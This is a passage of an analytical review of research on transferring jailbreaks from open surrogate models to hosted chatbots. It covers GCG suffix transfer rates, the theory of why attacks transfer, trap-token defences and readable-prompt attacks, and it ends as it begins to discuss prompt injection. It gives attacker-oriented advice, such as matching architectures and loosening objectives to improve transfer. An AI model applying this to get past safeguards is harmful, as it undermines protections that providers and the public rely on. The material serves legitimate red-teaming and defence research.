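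One likely reason is that the two models had different kinds of safety training. Meta trained the teacher partly through preference optimisation, which uses judgements of which of two replies is better. The student was trained only on finished replies. An attacker who distils a hosted model has the same limitation, because the API returns replies but not the judgements used to train the model.

The experiment is less decisive than it looks, though, because the teacher was so hard to attack directly. If GCG rarely finds a working suffix using the teacher's own gradients, it would rarely find one using the gradients of even a near-perfect surrogate. A fairer test would use a teacher that GCG can reliably break.

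A newer comparison also counts against the original conjecture about Vicuna. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) computed suffixes on three open models and sent them to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a successor to the model behind the early ChatGPT. Suffixes from Vicuna-13B worked on 2% of requests, compared with 5% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. If training on ChatGPT's outputs made Vicuna an especially good surrogate for OpenAI's models, its suffixes should have worked most often. OpenAI may have changed the model or its screening since 2023, possibly with Vicuna-based suffixes in mind, so the conjecture could still have been right at the time, but attackers can't rely on it now.

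Distillation probably helps somewhat, but a student that gives the same answers as its teacher on ordinary requests may still fail on different inputs than the teacher does. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers still don't understand in detail when and why suffixes transfer.

### Sibling models and ensembles

Attacks don't reliably transfer even between models from the same family, which seem like safer surrogates than imitations because the same developer trained them in much the same way. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't reliably work on Llama-2-13B-Chat, or the reverse. Again, this is partly because the attack was weak to begin with. Suffixes computed on the 13B model raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points.

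Ensembles didn't solve the problem either. Meade and colleagues computed three suffixes on each of three sets of surrogates from the GCG paper: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. Some of these suffixes worked on other models that had been fine-tuned only on example replies, but the average gain was zero on the preference-optimised models Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Computing suffixes on pairs of related preference-optimised models didn't help with models outside the pair.

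GCG adds up the surrogates' gradients for each possible token swap, so all the models in an ensemble need the same token vocabulary. Meade and colleagues couldn't combine Llama-2 with Gemma or Starling for this reason. The surrogates that are easiest to combine are therefore often closely related, which reduces the variety an ensemble is meant to provide.

### What a mismatch costs

For *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tried to test large technology companies' models through their APIs. They needed to train a surrogate, but they didn't know the target's training data, how common each class was in that data, or the target's architecture. Most earlier experiments had used the same data for the surrogate and the target, and often the same architecture.

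To measure how much a wrong guess about the hidden model weakens an attack, they set up three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they trained 24 classifiers, one for every combination of two image sources (Bing and Google searches), four class balances (from 50/50 to 20/80) and three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG). They ran seven attack algorithms on every classifier and tested the resulting adversarial images on all 24.

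Attack success fell most when the surrogate and target had different architectures. In that case the attacks were almost unsuccessful, according to the paper. They worked much better when the architectures matched, even if the two models' training images came from different search engines. An algorithm designed specifically for transfer beat the others in most conditions, but it too did much worse against a different architecture.

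The researchers also tried six edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. These edits beat the gradient-based attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task. This happened mostly when the surrogate's architecture differed from the hidden model's, so an attacker with a poor surrogate may do no better than someone using basic photo-editing software.

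When a target model was trained on four times as many images of one class as of the other, attacks easily made it mistake the rare class for the common one, whatever the surrogate's class balance. The reverse was very difficult. This favors attackers trying to evade filters for something rare, such as malware, because they want the rare class to pass as the common one.

Transfer was also harder on the easiest task, telling bicycles from motorbikes, where the classifiers made very few mistakes on ordinary images. All three tasks had only two classes, and the attacks could change pixels by up to 30% of the brightness range, so the success rates wouldn't apply to a large commercial image service. The ranking of the mismatches is more useful and suggests that an attacker should focus on matching the architecture before the data.

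A provider can also create a mismatch on purpose by training its model on adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues tested this defence on digit classifiers in 2016. When the training examples had changes of 15% of the brightness range, a surrogate attack with 40% changes fooled the target on 71% of images. The same attack computed with the target's own gradients fooled it on only 43%, because the defence had masked those gradients but not the surrogate's. When the training examples had changes of 30%, attacks of that size fooled the surrogate 94% of the time but the target only 1.3% of the time.

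Du and colleagues built a modern version for language models. Their defence fine-tunes a model so that an attacker's search favours a secret set of 100 rare "trap" tokens, which usually don't lead to a harmful answer. The fine-tuning adds about 16 megabytes of weights, roughly a thousandth of the size of the models they tested, so an attacker with the original model would have an almost exact copy of the target.

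A suffix attack designed for transfer succeeded against the undefended models on 89% of requests for Qwen-2.5-7B, 38% for Llama-3-8B and 81% for Vicuna-13B. When Du and colleagues sent suffixes computed on the undefended models to the defended versions, the reported success rate was zero for all three. Suffixes computed on a defended version sometimes still worked on the undefended one.

These zeros come with an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues don't count a harmful answer if the prompt contains trap tokens, on the grounds that the provider could trace it. When they attacked the defended models directly, with five different algorithms, they got 124 harmful answers in about 1,500 attempts and excluded 109 of them. This turns a success rate of about 8% into one of about 1%. (The abstract gives it as below 0.01%, apparently by misreading 0.01 as a percentage.)

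The exclusion probably matters less for suffixes computed on the original models, because nothing in those models draws a search towards the trap tokens. A random suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would contain one of them only about 2% of the time. So the near-zero transfer is probably real, but it was measured on models fine-tuned to defeat this type of attack. Suffixes computed on an open model could work much better against a version that a company has fine-tuned only to answer questions about its products.

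## Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attack computed on a surrogate works on the target if the same change misleads both models. The models don't have to be close copies. When an attacker can change thousands of input values at once, even a slight similarity between the models' gradients makes the attack far more effective than random changes.

### How much of the gradient carries over

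Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for this. Suppose an attacker changes an image by a small step of length s along the surrogate's gradient, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The target's loss then rises by about

$$\Delta J \approx s \cdot \lVert \nabla_x J_{\text{target}} \rVert \cdot \cos\varphi$$

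The term in double bars is the length of the target's gradient, and φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. cos φ is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the step makes the target's loss fall. An attacker with the target's weights can follow the target's own gradient, which makes the cosine 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers.

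If the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.1, the gradients are about 84 degrees apart, nearly perpendicular, and the transferred attack has only a tenth of the white-box effect. But for an image with 10,000 inputs, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the transferred attack is still ten times as effective as a random step. If a white-box step of length 1 is just enough to change the label, the transferred step needs a length of 10 and a random one needs about 100. These lengths assume that the target's loss keeps rising at the same rate along the whole step, which is most realistic for small steps and smooth models.

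The size of the target's gradient affects how well an attack transfers, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Developers can reduce the gradient by penalising complexity during training, which produces a smoother model that reacts less to small changes in its input.

A surrogate also works better when its loss is smooth. The loss of a very flexible model can have many narrow peaks, and retraining the model on a new sample of the same kind of data moves them. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail on every other model, because the peak isn't there. Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Attacks were more successful when the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the target's, and less complex surrogates typically did better.

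That comparison holds only between models of the same type. Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments showed that it doesn't make a simple model a good surrogate for a neural network.

### Shared features and overlapping directions

One explanation for why two separately trained models would have similar gradients is that they learn the same fragile features from their data. A fragile feature is a pattern that predicts the label but that a small change can reverse, such as a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They found that different models tend to learn similar fragile features, according to the summary by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*.

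Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, had already shown that an attacker can exploit such features without a surrogate. They calculated the average images of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7, then moved each digit a fixed distance along the difference between the two, towards the wrong class. People could still read the digits easily, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, the type most common in image recognition at the time.

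The researchers also built a case in which transfer fails. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. The researchers then marked two central pixels in every image, with opposite signs for a 3 and matching signs for a 7. The quadratic classifier could multiply the two pixels to tell the digits apart perfectly, but the linear one could not use the mark at all. Small changes still fooled each classifier, but those changes no longer transferred to the other. Two accurate models that are both vulnerable to attack therefore don't necessarily share a weakness. The mark was artificial, however, and the researchers left open whether the same effect occurs in any real dataset.

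Tramèr and colleagues also offered a geometric explanation. Each model has many adversarial directions around an input, so two models are likely to share some. If a direction needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient to fool the model, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can do so, or up to 100 when α is 0.1. An attacker's direction can therefore be far from the target's gradient and still work, as long as the step is long enough.

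In practice, the overlap varied a lot. With two small fully connected digit classifiers, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of those also fooled the target. With two convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the surrogate, and only 2 of those transferred. Random mixtures of the directions did better, fooling the target convolutional network 63% of the time.

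The researchers' distance measurements explain why larger changes transfer more reliably. Starting from a typical digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they had to go a distance of 1.64 before the first network changed its answer. A second network changed its answer at a point only 0.32 from there on average, or 0.63 if it had been trained on adversarial examples. The researchers' attacks used changes of length 5, which go past both points.

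*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) claims that transfer depends only on where the two models' decision boundaries lie relative to the adversarial example. This is true almost by definition, since an example that fools both models must be on the wrong side of both boundaries. The claim doesn't explain why the boundaries are so close together. The most plausible reason is that the models share features.

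### Similar representations in language models

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the cosine formula applies only loosely to language models. Researchers have instead compared models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. (This is the distillation study from the previous section, also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.) They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and noted which prompts had the most similar activations. They counted two models as similar if largely the same prompts had similar activations in both. They then tried each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on every model.

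For pairs of similar models, how well a jailbreak worked on one was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so similarity wasn't necessary. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The study measured how well one model's results predicted the other's, not the share of jailbreaks that transfer. A jailbreak can rank near the top on both models and still rarely work on the one that refuses more.

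The distillation experiment was meant to test whether similarity causes transfer. Distillation made jailbreaks transfer better and raised the similarity score, in one pair from 0.28 to 0.42. However, similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same pattern. The researchers attributed this to measuring similarity at only one layer of the model. Training may instead have changed something else that affects transfer.

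### The refusal direction

The study by Ball and colleagues, first published in October 2025 and since revised, looked more closely at GCG suffixes using four open models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of 100 harmful prompts, the researchers ran GCG 100 times from different random starts, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They used another language model to judge the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

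Their analysis relies on a model's refusal direction. To find it, researchers average the model's activations over many harmful prompts, average them over many harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. In earlier experiments, adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model refuse harmful ones less often. The suffix push is the amount by which a suffix moves the model away from refusal:

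$$\text{push} = a_{\text{prompt}} \cdot v - a_{\text{prompt+suffix}} \cdot v$$

Here v is the refusal direction and each a is a list of activations. If a harmful prompt scores 8 along v without the suffix and 3 with it, the push is 5.

The researchers mostly studied whether a suffix made for one prompt worked on the other 99 prompts in the same model. Push strongly predicted this in all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2, 13 on Qwen, 18 on Vicuna and 35 on Llama 2. When the researchers analysed several properties together, prompts that started further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, though this effect was not clear in Llama 3.2. Movement in other directions mattered less, and it raised the odds of success in two models but lowered them in the other two.

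A suffix was only slightly more likely to work on a prompt that was similar in meaning to the one it was made for, and this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

The researchers tested transfer on only one pair of models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and push again predicted which ones succeeded. Too few suffixes worked in the other direction to show a clear pattern. Llama 3.2 is harder to jailbreak than Qwen, so a suffix that gets past it may push harder than Qwen requires. Neither the cosine between two gradients nor Angell and colleagues' similarity score can explain this asymmetry, because both are the same in either direction, so the target's own resistance must also play a part.

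It is less clear that push causes success. A suffix that stops a model from refusing should also lower the model's activity along the refusal direction, so push partly measures the outcome it is used to predict. When Ball and colleagues changed GCG to favour suffixes with more push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at the two strongest. Rephrasing prompts to move them along the refusal direction also had the expected effect, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2).

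They did not test any hosted model. An API customer also couldn't calculate the push on one, because that requires the model's activations.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

If attackers optimise for too long, they can exploit details that only the surrogate has. That may be why longer optimisation eventually made Zou and colleagues' suffix less effective on other models. Early steps probably exploit large weaknesses that many models share, while later ones gain a little more from the surrogate's particular weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a similar problem with jailbreaks hidden in images, which tend to rely on features specific to one model and stop working after slight changes.

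An objective can also be too narrow from the start. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that GCG's loss contains two unnecessary constraints. It requires a fixed opening, even if the model would naturally phrase a harmful answer differently. It also counts every token of that opening, so it penalises trivial differences in wording or formatting near the opening's end. Both constraints exclude inputs that might have worked on many models.

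The researchers loosened both constraints. They guided the model towards the opening in other ways, so the optimised text no longer had to force it, and they counted only the first tokens in the loss. The average success rate on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3% with Llama-3-8B as the surrogate, and from 20.5% to 49.9% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Part of this gain came from the new attack being stronger on the surrogates themselves. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, but the ratio of the average rate on other models to the surrogate's rate barely changed, from 58% to 59%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, that ratio improved from 40% to 64%.

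The clearest sign of overfitting comes from varying the number of tokens included in the loss. When the researchers increased it from two tokens to the whole opening, attack success fell from 85.2% to 71.8% on the surrogate, Llama-3-8B, and from 21% to 2.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Elsewhere the paper reports 51.0% and 4.7% for what appears to be the same whole-opening setting, and the results varied widely between runs. With either set of figures, success fell proportionally far more on Llama-2-7B-Chat than on the surrogate. On Qwen2-7B, which has weaker safeguards, the number of tokens made almost no difference.

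This experiment changed the objective rather than the number of optimisation steps, so it doesn't directly confirm that running GCG for longer hurts transfer.

### Whether the target still recognises the request

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a suffix works by drawing the surrogate's attention away from the harmful words in the request. On this account, the suffix doesn't shift the target's attention in the same way, so the target still recognises the user's intent and refuses.

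To measure this, they removed one token at a time and recorded how much the model's prediction of the prompt's intent changed. In their main example, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model it was computed on, but only 35% on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share on the original model to 40%. The suffix's effect therefore depended on the exact order of its tokens, which supports the idea of overfitting.

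The example is weaker evidence that the target focused again on the harmful words. Their shares nearly doubled on the second model, but so did those of neutral words such as "how" and "a". Because the shares always add up to 100%, the other words gain when the suffix loses influence. The data show that the suffix became less distracting, but they don't establish that the model had a particular understanding of the user's intent.

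Lin and colleagues' broader results also show that transfer depends heavily on the target's resistance, as well as its similarity to the source model. GCG suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 1.4% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat, a larger model from the same family, but on 92.3% of requests to Vicuna-13B. The suffixes don't account for all of the Vicuna successes, because Vicuna answers some harmful requests without one.

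### What to expect from a much larger hosted model

These explanations are mostly compatible, but they lead to different expectations for a hosted model that is far larger than any surrogate.

| Explanation | Expectation for a much larger hosted model | Where researchers have tested the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | The attack keeps only the fraction of its white-box effect given by the cosine | Small classifiers of digits, malware and faces |
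| Overlapping directions | The attack works if its direction is among those the two models share | Small classifiers of digits and malware |
| Shared features or representations | Transfer improves if larger models become more alike | Image classifiers, and open language models of up to 70 billion parameters |
| Refusal direction | A suffix works if it pushes the hosted model far enough from refusal | Open language models of 1 to 13 billion parameters |
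| Overfitting | Looser objectives transfer better | Open models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Recognition of intent | Transfer gets worse if larger models understand requests better | Open models, GPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash |

Attacks could transfer better or worse as models improve. Angell and colleagues cite a hypothesis that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on similar representations. If so, the best open models could become better surrogates over time. But a model that understands language better may also be better at detecting a harmful request next to a string of nonsense. Both effects could be real, and these studies don't show which would be larger.

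The hosted models tested in these studies, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are now outdated. Yang and colleagues' looser objective improved transfer to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as the overfitting explanation predicts, but success on GPT-4 ranged from 13.5% on one set of harmful requests to 59.4% on another. Lin and colleagues found that plain GCG suffixes succeeded more often on GPT-4 than on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the opposite of what one would expect if the more capable model recognised intent better. However, they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 responded to a GCG prompt by explaining that the text was too jumbled to answer, which a phrase-matching rule could easily count as a jailbreak.

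A provider could test these explanations much more directly because it can compute its own model's gradients and activations. For any open surrogate, it could measure the cosine, the similarity score and the suffix push, then compare them with how often attacks from that surrogate succeed. None of these papers reports such a test on a hosted model.

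## Measured transfer to hosted language models

Researchers measure transfer by computing an attack on open models, sending it unchanged to a hosted model and counting how often it works. In 2023, suffixes made this way got GPT-4 to comply with nearly half of a set of harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any one of several attempts worked. Tests published in 2026 mostly found much lower rates on newer models, though readable prompts still worked more often.

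### The 2023 results

The best-known measurements are in the GCG paper by Zou and colleagues. They computed two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each optimisation used 25 harmful requests. They then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent them to five models hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

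| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (request alone) | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix, from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the suffixes may count | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

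In the GPT-4 column, the headline figure of 46.9% comes from trying the three suffixes and the joined version on each request until one worked. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without any attack. Asking it to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, which takes no optimisation, raised this to 13.1%. A single suffix raised it to 34.5% or 29.1%, depending on the surrogates, a gain of 26.5 or 21.1 percentage points over the rate without any attack.

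Even the 34.5% slightly overstates the attack's success, because it is the better result from the two Vicuna suffixes tested. An attacker with only one chance wouldn't know which suffix to send.

The researchers counted success even more leniently for PaLM-2, drawing eight replies for each prompt and counting a success if any of them was harmful. A 31.7% success rate under this rule could correspond to an average rate as low as about 5% for a single reply. For the bottom row, PaLM-2 had up to 32 chances to give a harmful reply to each request, while the GPT and Claude models had at most four because the researchers used settings meant to make those models give the same reply every time.

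Adding Guanaco to the surrogate models raised the single-suffix success rate on Claude-1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. The choice of surrogates made little difference on Claude-2, which complied with only about eight of the 388 requests even when one working suffix was enough to count as a success. Joining the suffixes into one prompt greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer prompt and responded with a request for clarification.

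The paper gives different headline success rates in different places. Its introduction reports up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a later passage reports 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, and the table reports 86.6% and 46.9%. The table's figures are the best to cite because the table also shows the baseline and counting rule for each.

The paper also reports nearly 100% success on GPT-3.5 after one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request. That figure doesn't measure transfer, because a person was adapting the prompts to the target.

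### How reliably the suffixes transfer

The main challenge to these results came from Meade and colleagues, who tested whether GCG suffixes are universal. They tried three suffixes from each of the original paper's surrogate sets on 13 open models. The average gain over the baseline was zero on three of those models.

An average of zero is a stronger result here than usual because the researchers counted any negative gain as zero. Gains and losses couldn't cancel out, so the average could be zero only if none of the suffixes helped. They also tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to compute them, which should have made success easier.

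Meade and colleagues judged replies with Llama-Guard, an open model that detects harmful content. They say the original study instead searched replies for stock refusal phrases, a method they call brittle. They also chose a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original requests contained the word "bomb".

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put these results in an appendix and drew no conclusions from them, because the companies might have patched their models against such suffixes without telling anyone, and because outsiders don't know what system prompts or filters surround the models.

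The weak transfer to GPT-4 could reflect a fix for this particular attack, a more robust model or a poor set of suffixes. A fix is plausible because Zou and colleagues shared their findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and they expected their published examples to stop working.

Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the original paper, and the two studies mostly address different questions. The original paper showed that some suffixes computed on open models work on hosted ones. Meade and colleagues showed that a typical run of GCG doesn't reliably find a suffix that works on most other models. They explicitly leave open the possibility that transferable suffixes exist for the models on which theirs failed.

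The studies also summarised their runs differently. For open models, Zou and colleagues reported the best of three suffixes, while Meade and colleagues reported the average. The choice matters even without transfer. In a replication, Meade and colleagues computed three suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on new requests to the same model. The best suffix succeeded on 59.7% of requests, and the average was 38.0%. The original paper had reported 84%.

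An attacker can run GCG many times and keep the best suffix, so the best result is a better measure of what is possible, while the average is more useful for estimating how many runs the attacker will need. To pick the best suffix for a hosted model, though, the attacker has to try the candidates on that model, where the provider can see them.

The two studies together also suggest that preference-based safety training doesn't by itself explain which models resist transfer. Meade and colleagues found that open models with this training resisted best. But they classified GPT-3.5 as having it too, and suffixes transferred to that model easily.

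### Gibberish suffixes on newer models

The idea that small open models can be used to attack the best hosted ones is still common. In 2025, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* called the transfer of suffix attacks "empirically well-established". In September 2026, CyberScoop introduced its interview with Matt Fredrikson, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, by saying that he explains how jailbreaks found on small open models had transferred directly to the most capable systems.

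Fredrikson is a co-author of the 2023 GCG paper and runs Gray Swan AI, a company that organises attacks on AI systems for prize money. The claim closely matches the 2023 experiment, which used surrogates of 7 and 13 billion parameters, so that paper is the most likely source. But Fredrikson may have had newer work in mind, and CyberScoop's summary doesn't include model names, a date or a success rate, so the claim is best treated as unverified. If it does refer to the 2023 paper, the models involved are now several generations old.

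Several papers from 2026 tested this kind of attack on newer models, often as a baseline for their own methods. Du and colleagues, whose "trap" defence appeared earlier, sent suffixes from three open models to hosted ones. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared a group of attacks it labels "white-box transferable", including GCG. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) compared its own readable prompts with transferred GCG suffixes. *SALSA* (2026) trained a model to write suffixes and compared it with AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier suffix generator.

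The table covers only the gibberish suffixes. A dash means that the paper's table of results doesn't give the detail.

| Source (all 2026) | Surrogate | Hosted target | Attempts per request | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | GPT-4o | 22% |
| | Llama-3-8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | GPT-4o | 20% |
| | Vicuna-13B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | GPT-4o | 1% |
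| | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 Mini | – | GPT-4o | 4% |
| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4.1 Mini | – | GPT-4o | 11% |
| | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4.1 Mini | – | GPT-4o | 3% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (GCG) | – | GPT-4o | One / several | – | 12.7% / 15% |
| | – | Claude Sonnet 4 | One / several | – | 1.3% / 2% |
| *SALSA* (AmpleGCG-Plus) | – | GPT-4o | Apparently 100 | – | 22% |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (GCG) | – | GPT-4.1 | – | – | 31.3% (16.3% with no attack) |
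| | – | GPT-5 | – | – | 0% (0% with no attack) |

The highest rate in the table, 31.3% on GPT-4.1, is only 15 points above the baseline. The 22% on GPT-4o is similar to some of the other rates, but if it took 100 attempts per request, the average rate per attempt could have been as low as about 0.25%.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* provides the clearest evidence of a decline in success rates. It ran GCG against three hosted models in the same experiment. On the first attempt, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 12.7% to GPT-4o and 1.3% to Claude Sonnet 4. Further attempts barely raised the success rate on the two newer models.

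An attack called "Adaptive" got past Claude Sonnet 4 on 11.9% of requests at the first attempt and on 44% when success on any attempt counted. A low single-attempt rate therefore doesn't rule out an attack if the attacker can keep trying.

Transfer rates also seem to differ by provider. *JailBound* (2026) optimised prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and sent them to many other models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted models had the lowest transfer rates, Google's Gemini models were in the middle, and several families of open models had the highest. Du and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, since attacks from their two best surrogates transferred much better to Gemini 2.0 Flash than to GPT-4.1 Mini.

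*JailBound* also provides some evidence that attacks can overfit to the surrogate. One version of its method selected the strongest prompts on the surrogate, while another looked for states in which the surrogate was most sensitive to changes. The second version transferred better. On Qwen2.5-32B, for example, it succeeded on 64.6% of requests, compared with 48.4% for the first.

### Why the measurements disagree

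Reported transfer rates to GPT-3.5 vary widely and are hard to interpret without the details of each experiment. *TAO-Attack* (2026) computed a single suffix on Vicuna-7B, using 25 requests and 500 optimisation steps, and reported 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo. *SALSA* reported 99%, apparently with 100 suffixes per request. Du and colleagues got 2% to 14%, depending on the surrogate.

These papers used different attacks, requests and standards for success, and a name such as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" can cover several versions of a model. A high success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo also poorly predicts the rate on newer models. *TAO-Attack* reports that its suffix beat two earlier methods on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash, but that absolute success rates remained low.

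Without a baseline, a suffix that lowers the attacker's success rate can look like a successful attack. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 54.5% of one set of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that the model complied with 62.0% of the same requests without a suffix. On the paper's other set of requests, the suffixes raised the success rate from 35.0% to 55.8%.

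Du and colleagues don't report a baseline for their hosted targets, so some of the successful attacks in the 22% on Gemini 2.0 Flash might have worked without a suffix. The 1% rate with Vicuna's suffixes suggests the baseline was low, but as the GPT-3.5 example shows, a bad suffix can suppress answers the model would otherwise have given. Their test set had 100 requests, so the difference between 4% and 3% on GPT-4.1 Mini is a single request.

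The low rates on recent models probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Most of these papers used GCG as a baseline for their own method, and researchers have little reason to tune a baseline well. Automated tuning made GCG considerably stronger in the *Claudini* experiments.

It is also unclear what stopped the attacks. A zero success rate on GPT-5 could mean that the model recognised the request, that the suffix had no effect on it or that a filter blocked the exchange. The reason hardly matters when judging whether a published suffix threatens the service today, but it helps predict whether the next attack will work, because a filter that catches gibberish may not stop a prompt in ordinary English.

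### Readable prompts

Readable prompts can transfer between models even if the models' gradients are unrelated. They work through their meaning, which any capable model can process, while a gibberish suffix depends on how particular models respond to particular tokens. High transfer rates for readable prompts are evidence that hosted models can be jailbroken, but not necessarily that white-box attacks transfer to them.

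*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* provides the best direct comparison. The strongest version of its attack succeeded on 46.7% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 18.7% to GPT-5, compared with 31.3% and 0% for GCG. Readability alone doesn't explain the difference, since the basic version succeeded on only 1.7% of requests to GPT-5 and several other readable attacks never succeeded on that model.

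In the earlier paper on the method, the attacker generates readable prompts on open models, such as Llama 3, using the models' raw scores (logits). The attacker then sends the finished prompts to the hosted model without seeing any of its internal values. On GPT-4 Turbo, this raised the success rate from 20.0% to 69.0% on one set of requests, but only from 7.0% to 20.0% on the other. Plain GCG suffixes, which are gibberish, did slightly better on that second set, at 21.0%, so readable prompts don't always transfer better.

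An attacker can also use an open model without its gradients or scores, by testing drafts on it in private. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), one model wrote prompts, another judged the replies, and the first used those judgments to improve its prompts. On gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, this search succeeded on 40% of 50 harmful requests within 10 attempts and on 90% within 100. If the search had been run on a hosted model, the provider could have seen every failed attempt and perhaps closed the account.

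The same paper gives some evidence that much of the prompts' success comes from their meaning. It compared sending only the final request of each prompt with sending the full text as one plain message. Across four open models, the average success rate was 37.5% with the request alone and 73.5% with the full text. The original multi-part format raised it to 97.5%, but the search had selected the prompts in that format, so the comparison favours it.

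Some attacks on recent hosted models need no surrogate. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) describes four attacks, one of them gradient-based, on models that reason before they answer. Its tests on closed models used two of the others, which need only black-box access. Of 100 requests, one attack succeeded on 33% with GPT-5 and 29% with Claude Opus 4.8, and the other succeeded on 38% with Claude Opus 4.8.

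Many of those successes may have been of little use to an attacker. On Claude Opus 4.8, the attack with the 38% success rate had an average harm score of 13.9. On the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, it had a 65% success rate and an average harm score of 42.2. The success rate was therefore about 40% lower on Claude Opus 4.8, but the harm score was about 67% lower.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found a similar success rate, 21%, in preliminary tests of readable jailbreaks transferred from open-weight models to hosted ones. The paper warns that extensive input screening, the details of which are secret, makes the underlying hosted models hard to assess. It left a full test for later, partly because of the cost.

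### Prompt injections

A transferred prompt injection is harder to carry out than a transferred jailbreak because the attacker typically wants an AI agent, a model that can use tools, to take a particular action, such as sending an email to the wrong person, rather than just say something.

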